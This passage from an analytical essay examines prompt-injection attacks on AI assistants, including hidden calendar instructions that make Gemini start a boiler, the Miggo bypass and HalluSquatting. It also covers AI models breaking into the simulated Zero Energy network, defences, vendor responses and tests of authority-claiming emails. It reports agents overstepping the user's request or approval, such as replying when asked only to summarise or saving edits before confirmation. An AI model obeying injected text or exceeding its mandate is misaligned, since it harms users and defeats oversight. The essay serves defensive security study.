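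AI models that can do security research are a newer reason for doubt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way to reach that level, as OpenAI defines it, is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened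 targets given only a broad goal.

The test is not direct evidence about assistants, because breaking into a network is a different task from finding text that gets past an assistant's defences. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The models also have limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a set of tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware but none in the top "Elite" category.

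Even so, a small drop in the time or equipment an attacker needs would raise the rating above medium. The score for preparation time goes from 0 to 1 if the work takes less than a month, and the score for equipment goes from 1 to 2 if one server can replace the cluster. A model that can get through a hardened network in under a day makes the first change plausible, at least for attackers who can use it without its safeguards. Until someone tests a defended assistant against such attackers, it is safer to treat the worst of these risks as high.

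Zero Energy also shows that threat analysis doesn't guarantee security. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network in its abstract as "threat-modelled" and says its design had been through a security review, but the models still found a way in.

In a later Lawfare essay, Brodt, Nassi and colleagues advise designers to assume that an attacker will get in, and to restrict what an agent is allowed to do. This could make risk assessments less dependent on guesses about attackers. In a TARA, such restrictions would lower the impact, whereas the reduction in the 2025 estimate comes entirely from lower likelihood. If a maker could limit the worst outcome of an attack to minor harm, the matrix would rate even a "very likely" attack as medium risk.

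### Would the method work for cars and robots?

The scales would need changes before anyone used them for the machines that worry Nassi most. The paper's example of critical harm to safety is the hijacking of a moving car. On the privacy scale, the theft of emails is also critical, and the team gave that rating to an attack that extracted one subject line. Because only the highest score counts, the two attacks would get the same impact rating. Under the matrix, a life-threatening attack that analysts judged "unlikely" would be a medium risk, the same as the spam attack on an undefended Gemini.

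Averaging the likelihood factors can also mislead. An attack that required something like Pegasus spyware would score 0 for equipment, but with a 3 on every other factor it would still average 2.5 and count as "very likely". An attacker has to meet all the requirements, so the hardest one should probably carry more weight.

Another method, from *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), addresses part of this by analysing how attacks combine. It uses attack-defence trees, diagrams that start from an attacker's goal and show the steps that could lead to it and the defences that could stop them. Each path is rated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used standard for security flaws, with the impact taken from the goal at the root of the tree. Nassi and colleagues also graph how their attacks connect, but they score each outcome separately.

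The tree method also distinguishes poorly between threats. When it was applied to healthcare systems, the scores were all similarly high because the analysis assumed no defences and covered only high-impact scenarios. Its advantage for Nassi's purpose is that designers can use it while still deciding what a system should do. Nassi's team analysed a product already in use and could confirm by experiment that most of the attacks worked. Designers of a robot that doesn't exist yet would have to score the threats without that evidence, then score them again once they could test attacks on a real machine.

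## Who should make assistants safe

Nassi thinks the company that makes an assistant should bear most of the responsibility for making it safe, partly because many users don't understand what they have allowed it to do. Nassi and colleagues add that good security should make a feature safe to use, but a worried user can usually only switch it off.

Nassi and colleagues still advise users to review their assistant's permissions, disable any agent they don't need and ask whether each function is worth the risk. Someone who never asks Gemini to open the windows loses nothing by disconnecting them from it. But this advice doesn't help people who want the feature, and the researchers want assistants to be safe for them too.

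Nassi took much the same view of the email worm in 2024. The team had built its test assistant on models from Google, OpenAI and others. Cohen and colleagues told Google and OpenAI about the worm but said it was not those companies' responsibility, because it exploited bad design in the system around the models, not a bug in the AI services. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*, similarly said the attack relied on user input that "hasn't been checked or filtered". Google classified the findings as intended behaviour on 30 January 2024, though its AI red team, which attacks Google's own systems to test them, later asked to meet the researchers about the impact on Gemini.

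With Gemini, the distinction between model and application matters less for assigning responsibility, because Google makes both.

Nassi's papers are about design, and he doesn't appear to have taken a position on the separate question of who is legally liable to compensate a victim. Someone could use his argument against a company that left out an obvious defence, but it is less useful when a company has done everything he recommends and an attack still succeeds.

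### The defences Nassi proposes

Nassi and colleagues base their estimate of the remaining risk on five defences, all of which act before an attack does harm.

| Defence | How it works | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating agents | Each agent passes only its output to the coordinating model | To stop one agent from influencing another directly |
| Limiting chains of actions | Only the coordinating model can start agents, and the user must approve any further tool an agent uses in one step | To stop a single request from setting off a series of harmful actions |
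| Rule-based checks | Fixed rules look for offensive words and for the symbol that calls up an agent | To block abusive replies and hidden calls to other agents |
| Control-flow integrity | The assistant needs approval for actions that involve outside data, or a policy forbids them | To stop outside text from starting agents or apps, or changing the assistant's long-term memory |
| Comparing results | The assistant works out what it would do with and without the outside data, and asks the user if the results differ | To detect outside text that has changed the assistant's behaviour |

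The rule-based checks deliberately contain no machine learning. Nassi and colleagues argue that simple rules are less vulnerable to jailbreaks and often easier to build than a trained classifier. But a list of forbidden words or symbols covers only what its author thought of.

Two of the defences, isolating agents and limiting actions per turn, would probably have done little against the boiler attack. It worked even though Gemini already isolated its agents. A limit on actions per turn would not have caught it because it started only one agent in each of its two conversation turns.

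Comparing what the assistant would do with and without outside text looks more promising. If a user's "thanks" starts the boiler only when the assistant has read the calendar titles, the assistant would ask before starting it. But the assistant has to do the work twice, and outside text often should change the result. A reply to an email, for instance, has to depend on the email's content. The team hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause.

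If an attack gets through, Nassi and colleagues want the assistant to tell the user what it has done and offer a way to reverse it, such as a button that closes the windows. This works for opened windows and deleted calendar events, but it can't take back an email subject or a video that the attacker already has.

### Defences at every stage

"The Promptware Kill Chain", by Brodt and colleagues, extends this approach to the whole attack and recommends that designers make every stage after the attacker's entry harder. An application that an attacker can enter is a smaller risk if it has no lasting memory, no route to other systems and no dangerous tools.

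They assess 21 classes of defence by the stage each one covers, how it affects usability, and how hard it is to install and maintain. A filter that looks for malicious prompts is easy to add and users don't notice it, but its makers must keep updating it as attacks change. Handling the user's request with one model and untrusted content with another gives stronger protection, but it requires a redesign and makes the conversation less flexible. Other defences limit the damage. An agent might get only the tools it needs for the current step, or a company might plant unique markers in sensitive data that raise an alarm when the data leaves.

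Brodt and colleagues conclude that every defence that prevents an attack outright significantly reduces usability, though they rate the reduction from programmable policies as low to high, depending on how strict the policies are. They also find that research has concentrated on the first two stages of an attack. They list three classes of defence against the spread of an attack to other agents or users, and none against reconnaissance.

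Layers of defense help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of two filters misses one attack in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both, provided the misses are independent. Two language models checking the same text could easily miss the same attack. A fixed rule that calendar text may never start the boiler adds more protection than a second model, because an attacker can't get around it by changing the wording.

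### Google's fixes and the 2026 calendar flaw

Nassi's team reported the Gemini attacks through Google's bug-reporting programme on 22 February 2025 and alerted a few Google employees directly. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy defences, and met the team online on 6 March. The 90 days ended in late May. On 26 June, Google asked the team to include its statement in the paper. The researchers presented the work in August.

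Google's statement lists three main fixes. Gemini would ask for approval before risky operations involving Workspace data, other applications or connected devices. It would do more to detect and remove suspicious links. A classifier would filter out malicious instructions in outside material. Google was already working on some of these fixes. Andy Wen told Wired that the research had "accelerated" their release, according to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

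Google said it had tested the fixes by rerunning the team's prompts and scenarios, along with numerous variations. This is a sensible way to check whether the reported attacks still work. But Google did the testing itself and gave no figures in its statement, so outsiders can't tell how many variations it tried or how different they were.

On 19 January 2026, the security company Miggo published another attack that used a calendar invitation. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the attacker hid instructions in the invitation's description, where Gemini would read them when the user asked a routine question about their schedule. Private meeting details could then end up in an event description that other participants could see at many companies. Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses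 via calendar invites* (2026) adds that Google used a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but the model missed this prompt because its instructions looked harmless. Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, said the attack got past the defences Google had added after the 2025 study. Google has since blocked the attack.

The flaw meant that an attacker could still use the same channel, a calendar invitation, about seven months after Google described its defences as robust. Google's original fixes may still have worked against the attacks they were built for. A check on suspicious web links would not have helped here, because the information leaked through the calendar itself.

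Miggo wrote its attack's instructions in natural language, which also suggests that a bypass may be easier than Nassi and colleagues thought. But Google had not deployed their full set of defences, so their estimate remains untested.

### Who answered for HalluSquatting?

In HalluSquatting, a model makes up an address, an application acts on it, and a site hosts the attacker's copy. A different company may run each one. Spira and colleagues contacted companies of each kind in 2026, and most of those that replied said the problem lay elsewhere.

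| Company | What it provides | Reply dated | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Code hosting | 4 February | The risk comes from models that hallucinate and agents that trust what they fetch |
| Cline | Coding tool | 4 March | The risk exists in any use of LLMs; Cline may add warnings |
| Cursor | Coding tool | 23 March | Its reward programme excludes requests to fetch untrusted code |
| Google | Coding tool and models | 22 April | The product team will decide whether to fix it |
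| OpenAI | Models | 6 May | Model responses are out of scope without a further, verifiable effect on an eligible service |
| OpenClaw | Personal assistant | 6 May | Someone who installs an add-on has chosen to trust it |
| Anthropic | Models | 7 May | The applications belong to other companies |
| xAI | Models | 7 May | This is a model issue, for its safety team |
| ClawHub | Add-on marketplace | 16 May | Assistants get the names wrong; the marketplace is at fault only if its checks fail |
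| NanoClaw | Personal assistant | 23 May | The damage stays inside the agent's isolated environment, as intended |

OpenClaw's argument is weak in this case. The user asked for a real add-on by name, and the assistant instead installed the attacker's version, which the user never chose to trust. The same objection applies to Cursor's argument. NanoClaw's answer is better because its design limits the damage, although the company acknowledges that an attacker who controls an agent can take any data the agent can reach.

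Each company can point to a real weakness elsewhere, so the problem can easily go unfixed. Nassi thinks the application should carry most of the burden, which would at least make one company responsible. Spira and colleagues suggest that applications always search for a project before fetching it. They also want hosting sites to require unique names or to reserve the names that models are most likely to invent.

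The application can't make an assistant safe on its own, however. For three ClawHub add-ons with Chinese documentation, the genuine add-on didn't appear in the marketplace's top ten results for a request in English, so an assistant that searched first could still have installed the wrong one. Requiring unique names would also be awkward for GitHub, where developers routinely copy a project and keep its name.

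### The case against asking the user

User confirmation is one of Google's main fixes, but Nassi has argued against relying on it since 2024. Cohen and colleagues called it "bad practice" to use a human as a patch for a system's vulnerability. They accepted that someone who checks every draft could stop the email worm, but nobody can check drafts when an assistant sends messages by itself. Spira and colleagues likewise think relying on human oversight is increasingly impractical, because people are adopting agents widely and the agents are becoming more autonomous.

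An assistant may act before even a careful user can approve or refuse. Brodt and colleagues list a July 2025 attack that bypassed Cursor's approval step and ran code. In January 2026, researchers found that Notion's AI saved its edits before the user approved them, which was enough to leak data. When the approval step works, people can still make mistakes, and someone who sees the same question many times a day may start approving everything.

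Nassi's own proposals still rely quite heavily on confirmation. Three of the five defences in the Gemini paper can end with a question to the user. The team also suggests a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort, and leaves it out of the risk estimate because it puts the burden of prevention on the user. Confirmations also put a burden on the user, but an ignored countdown lets the action go ahead, while an ignored confirmation doesn't.

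There is also a good argument for asking the user to confirm some actions. Wen told Wired that some things "should not be fully automated", and most people could answer correctly if an assistant asked whether to open the windows straight after they had said thanks. Confirmation is less useful for a link or a piece of code, because the user may be no better than the assistant at recognising an attack.

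### Can layers of defence be enough?

Google doesn't expect prompt injection to disappear soon. Wen hopes to reach a point where "the everyday user doesn't really worry about it that much", as quoted in Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. That would require attacks to be rare and do little damage, but not to stop entirely.

Schneier wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, that fixing the underlying weakness will need "some new fundamental science of LLMs". He also worked with Nassi on the kill-chain paper, which argues for layered defences. This is consistent with his view, because layers can reduce the harm while the weakness remains.

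Nassi largely agrees with Schneier about the cause and with Google about the practical response. According to Pass in *Generative AI is vulnerable to malware researchers warn*, his team wasn't telling people to avoid generative AI in 2024, and its 2025 risk estimate relied on layered defences. But he and his colleagues also wrote in 2024 that attacks "always get better, they never get worse", so a maker has to keep improving those defences after installing them.

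Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are more pessimistic in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026). Abdelnabi co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, and Bagdasarian has worked with Nassi on instructions hidden in images and sound. They argue that many future attacks won't look like hidden instructions. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if this is true, but if it is false, the same sentence is an attack, and the agent may not be able to tell from the wording.

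Their argument draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that says sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what authority it is shared. An attacker can lie about any of these, or describe them truthfully and give a false reason to act, such as that an important client has been waiting since Monday. A rule strict enough to stop every such lie will also block some honest requests.

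Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested existing defences on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to act. Two prompt-injection classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers received only the email, not the user's request, so they lacked the information to judge whether the claim was true.

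The results for models are more worrying. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority. SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88% of them. It also replied to 85% of the neutral emails, so much of the problem was a general failure to keep to the user's request. In a separate test, an automated attacker that targeted the context succeeded against an email assistant 96.7% of the time, compared with under 1% for a fixed set of attacks. A defence that stops familiar attacks can therefore still fail badly against an attacker that adapts.

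The impossibility argument is informal and narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies to a fixed policy that must decide without being able to check the facts, and it allows a maker to stop an attack by having the assistant refuse some legitimate requests too. Some refusals would rarely inconvenience the owner, such as refusing to turn on a boiler when text in a calendar invitation calls for it. But an assistant that ignored every claim in an email couldn't process the refund, so its maker would have to give it a reliable way to check the approval or leave the payment to a person.
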